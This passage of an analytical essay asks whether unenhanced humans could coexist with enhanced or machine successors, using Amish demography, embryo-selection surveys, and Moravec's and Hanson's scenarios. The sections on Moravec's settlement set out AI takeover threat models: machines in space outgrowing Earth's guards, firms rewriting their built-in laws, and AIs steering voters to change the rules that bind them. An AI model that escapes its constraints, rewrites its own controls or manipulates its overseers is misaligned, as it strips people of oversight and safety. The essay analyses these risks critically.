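Both end worse off than before if *b* is smaller than *c*. With the numbers in the table, they would both regret the race if *b* were below 2, even though neither could sensibly have refused it, and would be glad of it if *b* were larger. Kurzweil clearly believes that *b* is enormous. If he is right, people would enhance even without rivals.

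Parents choosing embryos face a weaker form of the same pressure. Companies now advertise a gain of about seven IQ points, at a cost of about $40,000. If two children compete for one place that always goes to the higher scorer, that gain raises a child's chance from 50% to about 63%, or from 37% to 50% if the other child's parents have already paid for selection. Either way it adds 13 percentage points, so the place would have to be worth more than about $310,000 to justify the price on competitive grounds alone. Few single contests are worth that much, though a lifetime of them might be. The pressure is greatest at the top. Selected children would be about four times as likely as others to qualify for a school that required an IQ above 145.

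The pressure from jobs stops when *V* no longer depends on the choice. This could happen if enhanced people moved into work that no unenhanced person could do and no longer wanted the jobs they had left. Ana would then compete only with people like herself, and would enhance only if *b* alone exceeded *c*. It could also happen if a machine did the job better and more cheaply than either Ana or Ben. They would then lose the job and its wages whether or not they enhanced, and enhancement would cost them 2 without helping them get the job.

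A ban would also work, and both applicants should vote for one, since each would get 5 instead of 3. Joy's relinquishment is in effect this ban applied worldwide. Moravec objects that each party would still gain by breaking the ban, so someone would have to enforce it.

Pressure to enhance can also come from social life. If Ana's friends began to talk through implants, she would lose some of their company each time another one joined, even if she had a good income and nobody wanted her job. Kurzweil's MOSHs become isolated in this way.

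### A growing minority that refuses

Kurzweil listed the horse and buggy among the things that few people still use. The Amish, a Christian people in North America who refuse to own cars and limit many other technologies, still use them, and their population is growing quickly. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 421,200 Amish in June 2026, counting children, in 33 American states and three Canadian provinces. They founded 43 settlements in the preceding year, and no existing settlement dissolved.

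The Amish population grew by 2.5% in that year and has grown by an average of 3.2% a year since 2017. The profile puts the doubling time at about twenty years, but its totals imply 22 years at the average rate and 28 at the latest one. Amish couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults. Hardly any of the growth comes from converts.

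These two figures are enough to explain why defection has not emptied the settlements. If each couple has *n* children and a share *r* of them stay, the next generation is *nr*/2 times as large as the last, ignoring those who die young or never marry. Five children and 85% retention give 2.1, so the community doubles in a generation even though about one child in seven leaves. It would shrink only if retention fell below 40%. A group with two children per couple shrinks if anyone leaves. With 1.6 children per couple, which is typical of rich countries, and 85% retention, a group would fall to about 2% of its original size in ten generations.

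American law also helps. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not compel Amish parents to send their children to school beyond the eighth grade, which children finish at about fourteen. Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security in 1965, provided they gave up its benefits, and in 2004 it allowed Amish teenagers to work in woodworking shops that use machinery. The school exemption probably raises retention, because young people with eight years of schooling have fewer opportunities outside the community. Justice William Douglas objected that the court had not considered what the children wanted. A community that withheld enhancement from its children would face the same objection, which would be stronger if the children could not make up the loss as adults.

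The Amish show that a minority can refuse its neighbours' technology for generations without dwindling. It is less clear whether they show what would happen beside enhanced successors. Gamma Interface's *You can always choose the buggy* (2026) attributes their survival to the indifference of a powerful society, on the grounds that they live in a few counties of Pennsylvania and compete for nothing that matters. In fact, the Amish live well beyond Pennsylvania, and they do compete for farmland, since cheap land is one of their reasons for founding settlements. But the main point holds. American voters could end the Amish's legal exemptions whenever they liked, and have left them in place partly because they would gain so little by ending them.

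The Amish also live among ordinary humans. An Amish carpenter has the same natural abilities as other carpenters, so he can earn a living by selling furniture to non-Amish customers. An unenhanced carpenter among successors might be able to sell only to customers who cared that a human had made the furniture.

People who refuse enhancement could also give up far more than people who refuse cars. The Amish give up convenience, but they still go to hospital. Suppose that enhancement offered an extra fifty healthy years. Parents who refused it would be asking their children to die young by their neighbours' standards, and nobody knows what share of those children would stay in the community. Genetic enhancement would give a dissatisfied daughter less reason to leave, since she could choose it only for her own children. Implants and uploading would be open to her at any age, so they would make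 it much harder for a community to keep its members.

### What people say they would accept

Surveys measure willingness in the general population, where families are small. *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits* (Awad, Colombatto and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,467 Americans and 623 people in China. The Americans were more willing to test embryos for medical conditions such as heart disease than for non-medical traits such as low intelligence or antisocial behaviour. Still, 61% were willing to test for non-medical traits, according to *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly when selecting embryos* (Dolan, 2026).

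When the researchers then showed participants test results and made them choose an embryo to implant, most of the distinction disappeared. Participants rejected embryos with a raised chance of low IQ about as often as embryos with a raised chance of heart disease (Uehiro Oxford Institute, 2026). People who object to a test in principle may therefore use its results once a clinic supplies them. However, the choice was forced and cost nothing, and no one had to go through fertility treatment. Avoiding low IQ is also a more modest aim than seeking abilities beyond the human range.

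Wording affects the answers a good deal. Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF* summarises a survey in which nearly three quarters of American adults supported screening embryos for health risks, but only about a third approved of predicting traits unrelated to disease. The 61% figure may be higher partly because "low intelligence" sounds like something to be cured.

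Americans view brain implants less favorably than gene editing to prevent disease. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 adults about computer chips, surgically implanted in the brain, that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. The chips would be bad for society according to 56% of respondents and good according to 13% (Becker's Hospital Review, *Public remains wary about brain chips, other biotechnology*). In the same survey, 30% thought gene editing that would greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease would be good for society, and 30% thought it would be bad (TechNewsLit, 2022). When Pew asked people in 2016 whether they would want a brain enhancement themselves, 32% said yes and 66% said no.

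These answers are weak predictors, because nobody could yet buy the enhancements in question. Opposition to in vitro fertilisation faded once people knew healthy children born through it, and a neighbour with a safe, useful implant might change more minds than any argument. Even if opinions stayed the same, the unenhanced would not remain numerous. If 61% of each unenhanced generation accepted enhancement, the rest had two children per couple, and no enhanced family went back to being unenhanced, fewer than one person in a hundred would be unenhanced after five generations.

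A small group with high fertility could matter more than the average respondent. In Pew's 2016 survey, about two thirds of highly religious Americans thought gene editing and brain chips crossed a line people should not cross, and religious people also tend to have larger families. The Amish are roughly one North American in a thousand. If their population kept doubling every generation, it would exceed thirteen million after five generations. Awad and colleagues recruited participants through an online platform, where very few Amish are likely to have answered, so polls may include hardly any of the people whose descendants would form a lasting unenhanced population.

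### Crumbs from the table

Ted Chiang's short story "Catching Crumbs from the Table", later retitled "The Evolution of Human Science", appeared in *Nature* in June 2000, two months after the symposium. It has no characters and is written as a journal editorial. In the story, genetically altered "metahumans" have advanced so far that ordinary scientists can no longer discover anything fundamentally new. Instead, these scientists work out what metahuman results mean and how metahuman devices function.

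Chiang's ordinary humans are safe and keep their laboratories, but hardly any parents still choose the treatment for their children. A treated child who grew up among metahumans would become incomprehensible to its parents, and one kept away from them would grow up deprived. The payoff table leaves this out. Parents want their children to do well, but they also want to know them, and a large enough advantage could make that impossible. Absorption might then slow down just when enhancement became most powerful. Kurzweil's small steps would avoid the problem only if parents and children took them together.

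The scientists lose the chance to be first. This would be no loss to most people, who have always depended on discoveries they could not have made or even followed. Being outclassed also doesn't necessarily spoil an activity. People have kept playing chess, and watching each other play, since a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Science may be harder to enjoy in this way, because every chess game is new, whereas a scientist may be working on a problem that has already been solved. A mathematician who had spent twenty years trying to prove a theorem might not be pleased to receive the proof, though one who just wanted to know whether the theorem was true would be delighted.

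Losing the ability to check successors' work would affect everyone. Patients who cannot follow a medical paper can now rely on other humans who can, and who will argue in public if it is wrong. If only successors understood the design of a dam, the people living below it would have to take the successors' word. They would not be completely dependent, because people can often test a thing without understanding it. Doctors can run a trial of a drug whose chemistry they do not understand, and engineers can load a model of the dam until it breaks. But people have to decide what to test for, and the unenhanced might not know enough to choose correctly.

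The loss would probably be hardest for a few holdouts, like Kurzweil's MOSHs, scattered among successors. In a town where almost everyone had stayed unenhanced, scientists would still have colleagues at their own level, and parents could still expect to understand their children.

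## Could the two populations live apart?

Unenhanced people would find it easier to keep their own schools, laws and scientific colleagues if the successors lived elsewhere, most obviously in space. Bernal wrote that one world might not have room for both types of human, in which case the better organised would reduce the numbers of the others until they were no longer a serious inconvenience. He saw settling space as "a very convenient solution". Those who moved there would leave the whole Earth to the old humanity, which they would regard with "a curious reverence".

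But Bernal also suggested that Earth might become "a human zoo", so intelligently managed that the people in it would not know they were being kept for observation and experiment. He thought this should please both sides, since the scientists would get their knowledge and the humanists their good life on Earth.

Unenhanced people could not tell whether they possessed the Earth or lived in the zoo, because in both cases they would farm, vote and quarrel without detecting any interference. People who possessed the Earth could refuse an experiment, but people in the zoo could not, because they would not know about it. People in the zoo would survive, and would be secure for as long as the research needed a healthy population, but their votes would count only when the keepers did not mind the result. The zoo would also hardly separate the two populations, because the keepers would have to work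 all over the planet to manage it unnoticed.

### Moravec's settlement

Moravec, the roboticist who told the Stanford symposium that nobody could stop the technology, had already worked out terms on which the two sides might separate. He described them in *The Age of Robots* (1993), repeated them almost word for word in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), and developed them in his book *Robot* (1998).

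Once robots did all the work, the owners of automated firms would still collect profits, but Moravec expected everyone else to outvote them. In the United States, the easiest way to redistribute the profits was through Social Security, the state pension, which already moves money from workers to the retired. The government would top it up with taxes on robot-run firms and gradually lower the retirement age until people retired at birth. Moravec kept the word "pension" because he had in mind "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". He pointed to Switzerland and the Gulf oil states as examples of how people might live, with foreign workers there already in the role he expected robots to fill. Large countries would matter less, and people would form small "tribes", each taxing the firms on its territory, though not so heavily that the firms left.

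Only humans would vote. Moravec had few qualms about this, because an engineer can build a robot to enjoy serving. Voters would control the firms partly through ordinary company law, under which a corporation can own property and sign contracts but has no right to continue existing. They would also have the law built into the machines. Moravec imagined a corporate mind in which large reasoning modules would work out plans and much simpler modules would rate how desirable each outcome was. The simpler modules would contain the law, perhaps the entire body of corporate law, with weights to settle conflicts between its parts. A firm built this way might look for creative interpretations of a rule, but it would not want to cheat.

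A firm could still become an outlaw through accident or malice, so the built-in laws would include "police clauses" that make the other firms act together against it, by refusing it services or, if necessary, by force. Antitrust clauses would make any firm that grew too large split up, and others would limit the powers that firms could sell to people.

In Moravec's scheme, people on Earth could improve their health, looks, strength, intelligence and lifespan "within broad human bounds". These bounds are looser than the present human range, so some of the people who stayed would count as mildly enhanced. Anyone who wanted more would have to become what he called an Ex, giving up legal standing as a human being, and with it police protection, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, an Ex would receive enough money to set up a comfortable home in space and could do as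 she liked there, without help or interference from Earth. Moravec thought voters might let people hedge by being copied, with one copy staying on Earth after a psychological adjustment that made it prefer to stay.

In *We, robots?*, a review of Moravec's *Robot*, Dewdney (1999) worried at first that Moravec had turned authoritarian, then concluded that all the regulation was a way to get superintelligences off the Earth. That reading is fair and explains much of the scheme's appeal. Nobody has to become posthuman or give up hope of doing so, and the most dangerous minds would be better off in space, where sunlight and vacuum suit machines but harm human bodies.

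### How long he expected it to last

*The Age of Robots* doesn't state what becomes of the Earth. Its last part follows the Exes outwards as they trade, merge and eat one another, and Earth is just the slow, tame place they came from. Moravec was more explicit in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview with Platt for *Wired*. When Platt objected that the system seemed fundamentally unstable, Moravec replied, "It is unstable." He expected the machines in space to outgrow those on Earth and eventually to want the planet for themselves. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, though he thought the takeover would be swift and painless.

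Moravec designed the settlement to be temporary. His synopsis of *Robot*, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, describes a comfortable retirement for people "before we fade away", with tame superintelligences to protect them "for a while". Hal Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, also read him as predicting only "temporary stability".

Hans Moravec did not think of humanity's end as a loss, because he regarded the machines as humanity's children and expected them to remember their parents in great detail. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* includes part of a draft book in which a growing region of pure computation records whatever it consumes, without anyone asking for consent. Whole biospheres go on living inside it as simulations, unaware that anything has happened. At a workshop on his *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1993), Moravec suggested that the machines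 might instead offer humans an improved synthetic home in exchange for all of Earth's raw materials. Everyone who accepted would become an upload, so the bargain would end the unenhanced population by absorbing it.

### Who guards the border?

Moravec gives the job to the tame firms, whose police clauses voters could widen into a planetary defence. But he also expected space to develop faster than the Earth, because it would be less restricted and more competitive. If so, the guards' lead would run out. Suppose that they start *R* times as strong as everything outside, that their strength doubles every *a* years, and that strength outside doubles every *b* years, where *b* is the shorter time. The two sides are then level after

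*t* = log₂*R* ÷ (1/*b* − 1/*a*) years.

If Earth starts with a thousandfold lead, and the doubling time is ten years on Earth and five in space, space catches up in about a century. A millionfold lead lasts about two centuries. If defence is easier than attack, so that the guards can hold off an enemy ten times as strong, they gain another 33 years.

Voters could let the guards grow faster, but only by loosening the restrictions that keep them under control. Or they could slow the Exes' growth in space, but that would break the promise to leave them alone. Earth's best hope might be that the Exes never unite, because an Ex that is watching a thousand rivals may have little strength to spare for a conflict with Earth. Even then, a single Ex with enough strength could start one.

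The settlement would also add to the other side's numbers. Voters tax large and dangerous plants on Earth heavily, while firms need enormous research projects to keep their jaded human customers interested. A firm would therefore put its research division on an asteroid, where a small seed colony could build itself up from local rock. But some firms would fail, as Moravec intends. When a parent company went bankrupt, its division would be left in space with nobody to answer to. Its built-in laws would rarely apply so far from people, and it could rewrite itself. Moravec described the result to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". A bankruptcy court could perhaps hand each abandoned division to a surviving firm, but missing even one might be enough to produce such wildlife.

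The firms would have no strong reason of their own to stay, because as a group they hand over goods every year and get back only the money they paid in taxes. Those taxes fund pensions, which the pensioners spend on the firms' products. Each firm needs customers to pay its own tax bill, but a division that stopped paying taxes could do without them. Unless people owned something the firms needed, such as land or shares, only the built-in laws would make the firms keep supplying goods.

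Humans would have to write those laws well and keep them in force everywhere. Tribes that use low taxes to attract firms might also compete for them by asking for weaker built-in laws. Moravec told Blair that the plan needed "a little bit of human collusion", with international rules on the model of the United Nations or the World Bank. He also expected firms to study human psychology so closely that they could steer their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters on whom the rest of the settlement depends, so a firm that could not break a law might still lead people to want a different one. A clause that forbade this while permitting advertising would be very hard to draft.

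### Cheating and leaving

Moravec thought that if conversion were simply illegal, some people would do it in secret, with "potential for very ugly confrontations" when others found out. He proposed making it attractive to leave. That should satisfy people who want to explore, but not a politician who wants a hidden second mind to win elections at home, because moving to an asteroid wouldn't help her do that.

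To catch her, the guards would need to know what was inside her head. Moravec's robots would be "sleepless sentries" and "prescient detectives", so they could probably find out, but they would have to inspect everyone else's head as well. That would be a serious intrusion in a settlement meant to leave people in charge of their own affairs. Someone would also have to decide how much memory is too much. Voters who had already improved themselves up to the limit might well want to raise it a little, and their children might want to raise it again.

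Leaving would become less attractive with time. The first Exes would settle an empty frontier, while later ones would arrive among minds that had been improving for generations. Moravec wrote that being eaten might be routine for those "who dally too long on slow Earth", although some might escape to the stars and others might negotiate the terms of their absorption. Easton (1999), in *The Reference Library*, drew the same warning from *Robot*, that latecomers would have to move fast. A woman born in 2200 might want to convert as much as the pioneers did, but her only legal way could be close to suicide. More people would then be tempted to break the law, at about the time the guards were losing their lead.

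Emigration would be a smaller problem while it remained safe. Bernal guessed that a tenth of people would choose transformation. If that share of each generation left Earth and the remaining couples had two children each, Earth's population would halve in about 160 years. An average of slightly more than 2.2 children per couple would keep the population steady.

### When Earth becomes worth taking

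Moravec reassured his readers that a superintelligence could grow for a very long time "before making the barest mark on the galaxy". It would fill the solar system much sooner. Humanity now uses roughly twenty trillion watts, and the sun gives off about twenty trillion times as much, or 44 doublings more. Starting from humanity's present use, successors whose energy use grew by 2% a year would need all the sun's output after some 1,500 years. If their use doubled every five years, they would need it after 220 years, and if it doubled every two years, after 88.

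Settling other stars would not relieve the pressure for long. If settlers have a fixed top speed, the volume of space they can reach grows only as the cube of time, and steady doubling would eventually exceed it. Growth would have to slow eventually, but nothing in the settlement ensures that it slows before affecting the Earth.

Rock and metal might run short before sunlight. The asteroid belt, where Moravec's firms would start, has about 1/2,500 of Earth's mass. Earth contains about half of the solid material in the inner solar system. Jupiter is far heavier, but it is mostly hydrogen and helium and has strong gravity. A civilisation that had used up the asteroids, Mercury and Mars would have a reason to mine Earth. It would gain very little by taking the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is less than a billionth of the sun's output, but collectors built closer to the sun could unintentionally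 darken the planet.

Moravec expected competition to push the Exes towards using matter more finely, so that they would need less of it for each thought. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, he estimates that if every hundred atoms stored one bit, a single solar system could hold 10³⁰ cities of a million human-scale minds each. But the same competition would make idle matter look wasteful, and that would include most of a planet full of unenhanced people, because the Exes could use its rock for computing.

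Reviewers of *Robot* described something like Bernal's zoo for the people left behind, though they did not mention him. Booklist (1998) described the book's Earth as a nature refuge, and The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) said that people might be reduced to animals in a preserve, or pets. A refuge lasts only while its neighbours agree to leave it alone or someone stronger makes them, and once Earth's guards had fallen behind, it would depend on that agreement alone.

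### Dyson's comets

The physicist Freeman Dyson was more hopeful that distance could prevent conflict. In his 1972 Bernal Lecture in London, he credited Bernal with seeing that dispersal into space would let the species split "without intolerable strife and social disruption". He also had a better idea than Bernal of where the emigrants might go.

Dyson thought planets hardly mattered. Roughly one comet a year falls into the region near the sun and eventually breaks up there. If this has happened throughout the life of the solar system, thousands of millions of comets must remain. They are rich in water and the other chemicals that life needs, and their combined surface area would be a thousand to ten thousand times the Earth's. If other stars have as many, habitable comets would be about a light day apart or less. A light day is nearly six times the distance from the sun to Neptune, so groups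 in conflict could live far apart.

In *Disturbing the Universe* (1979), Dyson imagined "a million species spreading through the galaxy", some of them insane. There would be conflicts and tragedies, but no one would rule everything, and the sane would survive better in the long run. Twenty years later he gave the same advice more urgently, writing that "one planet is not enough". According to Foresight Institute's *freeman dyson on new species of humans*, he now thought that humans would inevitably divide into different species and that letting this happen without restraint would be a disaster.

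Dyson's argument works well for the beings he had in mind. He expected biological engineering to make the comets habitable, and creatures adapted to live there would have little use for the Earth. Distance protects best when the two populations want to live in different places. Minds running as software would need power, however, and at a thousand times Earth's distance from the sun, sunlight is a million times weaker. Unless they could run on fusion, using hydrogen from the comets, they would do better close to the sun, and therefore close to us. Having many species also protects intelligent life as a whole more than it protects any one species. If there were a million species, one could die out without much harm to the rest, and it could well be the one that had refused to improve itself.

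The history of seafaring also counts against relying on distance. In *One Species, or a Million?*, the anthropologist Ben Finney expects people who settle space to change quickly, first in their cultures and later in their bodies. He describes how humans invented clothes, rafts and canoes to spread to places their bodies did not suit, and how the oceans kept many of their descendants apart for thousands of years. Then European navigators learned to sail between the continents and connected the scattered branches of humanity in a single economy. Peoples around the world were killed or subjugated as a result. The sea had protected them only until others could cross it in force. Dyson expected affordable transport into space within about fifty years of his lecture. It is late, but when it comes, it will carry people back to Earth as well as away from it.

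### Peoples who already live apart

Some peoples have kept out of that single economy. In October 2025 the campaign group Survival International counted 196 groups in ten countries who avoid contact with outsiders, most of them in the Amazon. The number is uncertain because much of the evidence is aerial photographs, abandoned camps and neighbours' reports. Survival warned that half of these groups could be gone within ten years unless governments and companies acted. It estimated that logging threatens nearly two thirds of the 196 groups and mining about two fifths.

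Contact has often been deadly even when nobody intended harm. Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, collected records of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. The epidemics killed more than 11,000 people, mostly through measles, influenza and malaria, and death rates fell with time since peaceful contact. About half of the Nahua people of Peru died within a few years of meeting loggers in 1984. Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014), in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, studied 238 surviving populations in Brazil and found that all had suffered heavy losses, but most were growing again within a decade of contact. That sample excludes peoples who died out completely.

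The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, are among the best protected isolated peoples. India forbids outsiders to approach and patrols the surrounding waters. When the islanders killed an American missionary who landed in 2018, India did not prosecute them. In 2025, India arrested another American who had reached the beach.

These reserves work because the stronger side polices its own people. The Sentinelese could not keep out the Indian navy, but India keeps its own people away from the island. In the Amazon, the danger comes largely from loggers and miners who enter protected forest illegally, far from any police station. Similarly, even if almost every Ex respected the border, protecting the Earth would require someone to stop the few who did not, and Moravec's settlement gives the Exes absolute freedom and no police. Reserves are also safest where they have little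 that outsiders want. North Sentinel is a small island with little to sell, while the Amazon has timber and gold.

The comparison with isolated peoples is too gloomy in one respect, because disease caused many of the deaths after contact and software does not spread disease. An isolated group may also have only a few dozen members, so a single epidemic can wipe it out. Earth would start with billions of people who knew that the successors existed and had agreed to terms with them.

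The comparison with isolated peoples is too hopeful in other ways. Isolated peoples feed themselves, but Moravec's pensioners would depend on firms for their food, so closing the border completely could starve them. Many of those who defend isolated peoples do so because they see them as fellow humans with the same abilities and rights. An Ex that had redesigned itself fifty times might not see the people of Earth that way.

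A population that shuts out all outsiders also loses the help they could give. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), software minds warn the biological people of Earth a few days before a deadly burst of radiation arrives from space. The software minds urge them to upload or take shelter, but many suspect a trick and refuse, and most of Earth's people die.

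## Could unenhanced people live on property once their labour is worth little?

Moravec's pensioners would live on taxes, so they would have an income only while someone made the firms pay. People who owned part of the firms would have a claim that did not depend on a pension law. In "If Uploads Come First", the economist Robin Hanson (1994) argued that such owners could grow rich from an economy that no longer needed their work. He wanted the two populations to live side by side, and thought it unwise to banish uploads "into space, the seas, or the attic", since violence is more common between groups that live apart.

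Hanson assumed that engineers would learn to copy a brain before they could write a program of equal ability. So far, software has advanced faster than brain copying. Most of his argument still applies, because it depends on how cheaply someone can duplicate a skilled worker, and he recommended the same preparations whichever came first.

### The lawyer who copies herself

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. An investor offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have her training but none of her possessions and might start life owing the price of its computer. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough to repay the loan and still find life worth living. As long as lawyers earn more than this minimum, another copy is worth making, and it can start work at once.

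Most uploads might refuse such offers, but copies of a few willing ones could fill the whole profession. Lawyers' wages would fall to about the lowest that any capable upload would accept, and a large fraction of contract lawyers would be copies of that upload. Copies would borrow money to train for trades that no upload had learned. Lenders would favour uploads who valued life even when it was hard, so wages could fall towards an upload's subsistence level.

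An upload could live on a wage that would leave a human to starve. Hanson describes an upload with a body seven millimetres tall that thinks about 260 times as fast as a person and uses 16 watts, while a human body at rest uses about 100 watts. For each year's worth of thinking, the upload therefore needs roughly 1/1,600 as much energy as the human, even without counting the human's house and farmland.

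### How owners could gain

Hanson expected total wealth to rise because there would be so many more workers, even though each would earn less. Uploads would spend much of their pay on repaying the loans that funded their creation, and that money would go to the owners of the lending firms. If most people held a similar mix of assets, including shares in those firms, he argued, they could gain more as owners than they lost as workers, and could keep getting richer without working.

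People whose main asset was their ability to work would have to buy other assets before their labour lost its value. Hanson suggested that they exchange fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. They would get good terms only while few investors expected uploads. Once a company announced that it had copied its first brain, investors would pay little for a share of a young accountant's future wages.

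Hanson granted that many people would fail to prepare and would then demand help. He thought politicians should respond by taxing uploads and copies rather than banning them. He also opposed delaying uploading, because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, and copies of the first few dozen uploads might then fill almost every job before anyone else could compete.

Hanson later expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). Interviewing him on The Jim Rutt Show, Jim Rutt said that uploads, or ems, very quickly become the basis of the whole civilisation. The economy doubles about once a month, and the whole era may last only a year or two by human clocks. Humans retire almost immediately and live mostly outside the crowded cities where ems work. Those who own shares or land grow rich, while those with no savings, insurance or generous relatives may go hungry. At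 that speed, someone who took three months to sell a house and buy shares would miss three doublings and end up with an eighth as much as a neighbour who already owned the shares.

### Hanson against Hughes

In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), James Hughes called the 1994 article a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson and Hughes then argued about it on a World Transhumanist Association mailing list in March and April 2006.

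The scenario alarmed Hughes partly because he thought it could happen. He owned some mutual funds but felt that "unaccountable elites" controlled his future, and he asked Hanson to consider the billions of people who live on a few dollars a day. Most people would have little confidence that they would be better off in a world where their labour was worth almost nothing. Hughes wanted a basic income, which would pay everyone a regular sum whatever they owned. He also wanted governments to slow the change. Hanson had spoken at Oxford of an economy that doubled every couple of weeks, and Hughes called such a rapid transition dangerous and anti-democratic.

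Hanson replied that he had never predicted rule by an elite. His scenario was compatible with either concentrated or widespread ownership, and he had started by assuming light regulation because economists usually do. But he insisted that some consequences were very hard to avoid. An employer will not pay a worker much more than it costs to make another one, so high wages for uploads would require governments to prevent most potential uploads from existing.

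In Hanson's example, an upload costs $1 a year to run and the law sets a minimum wage of $100 a year. An upload called John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost him $1 million a year, but he could secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000, and the copies would not complain. To catch him, inspectors would have to check every computer that could run an upload, and do so in every country, or he would move. Hughes agreed that this would take global governance. He was willing to accept that, because better technology might make inspection cheap, and he was equally willing to limit copying. He argued that people who do not yet exist have no rights, so an upload that nobody creates has lost nothing. Hanson thought that creating a life worth living was good, and that preventing vast numbers of such lives must count against a policy of high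 wages.

Hanson and Hughes also disagreed about who should pay whom. Hanson divided the people in his scenario into eight possible classes, according to whether they were human or upload, rich or poor, and copied many times or few. Each copy of an upload might be very poor, he noted, while its million copies together owned a fortune. A human might have a far larger income than an upload and still be closer to starvation, because humans cost so much more to keep alive. Hughes answered that "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you", whether the recipients were humans or uploads.

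His answer works fairly well for deciding whom to tax, since wealth is the same whether or not its owner is biological, but less well for deciding whom to pay. An equal payment just large enough to keep an upload running would be too small to feed a human. A payment large enough for humans would let each upload finance hundreds of copies, each entitled to the same payment. A basic income could survive only if the law limited copying or gave humans larger payments, and uploads might fairly ask for a justification of either rule.

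Hanson and Hughes both gave the weakest claim to help to people who stay unenhanced by choice. Hanson thought the high cost of keeping humans alive counted for much less when they had refused to become "cheaper-to-assist uploads". Hughes agreed that "neo-Amish" humans who refused the technology would have only a weak case for special help, although he wanted a more attractive way to think about accommodating them. Their view seems too harsh, because uploading would kill these people if the biological theorists of consciousness are right.

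### A shrinking share of a growing fortune

People who live on property need not keep up with the successors, as a simple case shows. Suppose that the economy doubles every year and that human investments do as well as everyone else's. Each year, humans spend 1% of the wealth they had at the start of the year and reinvest the rest. If they start with 100, they have 200 after a year, less the 1 they spent, which leaves 199. Their wealth multiplies by 1.99 a year while the economy multiplies by 2, so after *t* years their share of it is

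(1.99/2)^*t* = 0.995^*t*

of what it was at the start. It halves in about 138 years. Meanwhile they are getting richer at a tremendous rate. After ten years, a household that began with $1,000 has about $974,000, even after its spending. Hanson told readers who did not want to be copied to expect exactly this, "a rich but marginalized lineage".

The owners' share falls slowly because they spend little. If they spent 10% of their wealth a year, their share would halve in under fourteen years. Each person's share would also fall faster if families were large. In a community that doubled every 22 years, as the Amish population does, each member's share would halve in about 19 years, even if the community spent only 1% of its wealth a year.

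If economic growth needed energy in proportion, the sun's output would allow only about 44 doublings, not 138. After 44 doublings, the thrifty owners would still have four fifths of their original share. They might find life harder after the boom, because if returns fell below 1% a year, spending 1% of their wealth each year would shrink it.

### When rent grows with the economy

Growing wealth is not much use if the price of food and shelter rises as quickly. In his blog post *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson accepts that richer rivals might outbid your descendants for scarce things such as homes with a sea view. He thinks they would still survive, because interest rates have long been high and modest savings today could support many of them, provided that property rights stay secure. The argument depends on whether necessities become more expensive, as scarce homes might, or cheaper, as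 computers have.

Suppose Maria has no wage and pays her living costs at the end of each year. If her costs stay fixed while her investments double annually, she needs only enough savings to cover one year. If she has more than that, she gets richer every year. Now suppose her costs are mostly rent and energy, whose prices double every year along with the economy. Let *W* be her savings and *R* her costs in the first year. Her savings then fall by *R*/2 every year relative to the size of the economy, and they run out after 2*W*/*R* years.

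| Savings at the start | If living costs stay fixed | If living costs double every year |
|---|---|---|
| Six months' costs | Gone after 1 year | Gone after 1 year |
| Two years' costs | Grow for ever | Gone after 4 years |
| Ten years' costs | Grow for ever | Gone after 20 years |
| A hundred years' costs | Grow for ever | Gone after 200 years |

In the right-hand column, growth hardly helps her, because the rent grows as fast as her savings. If only a fifth of her costs rose with the economy, ten years' worth of savings would last about ninety years. The very rich could outlast any plausible boom. People with few assets, though possibly becoming millionaires on paper, would be ruined early in it.

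How far rents would rise is uncertain. The economist Philip Trammell writes in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay with Dwarkesh Patel, that land and other natural resources now earn about 5% of the world's income. If they kept that share while output doubled, the average acre would earn twice as much, because the amount of land is fixed. Trammell expects the share to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, though perhaps not for a long time. Rents would then have risen about twenty times as much as output.

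Land prices vary widely from place to place, however. The price of a typical American house now buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Successors might want deserts for solar panels and cold rivers to cool their computers long before they wanted farmland, so people who moved to the right places might escape high rents for decades. High energy prices would be harder to escape, because a power company can sell the same electricity to a household or a data centre.

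The safest property to own would be the land one lives on, with its own water and power. Rising rents would not affect the owner unless the government taxed the land on its market value. The tax would then rise with rents, and the owner might have to sell.

### What would human work be worth?

People might also keep earning wages. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) assumes that enough computing power can do every kind of valuable work, including a therapist's, and that computing power grows without limit. Human workers still earn a wage in this model because computing power always has other uses, so a worker can be paid the value of the computing power she saves. If replacing an electrician would take thirty units of computing power, and one unit adds a dollar an hour to output, she can earn thirty dollars an hour. She will still earn thirty dollars an hour when the economy is a million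 times larger, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, all of today's computers together 10²¹, and the computers of the distant future up to 10⁵⁴. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains perform about 80,000 times as many operations as today's computers, so total computing capacity would have to double about sixteen times to match them. This comparison probably overstates the value of workers' labour, because wages depend on how much computing a job takes when a machine does it efficiently. A pocket calculator, for example, does a clerk's sums with a minute fraction of the computing that the clerk's brain uses.

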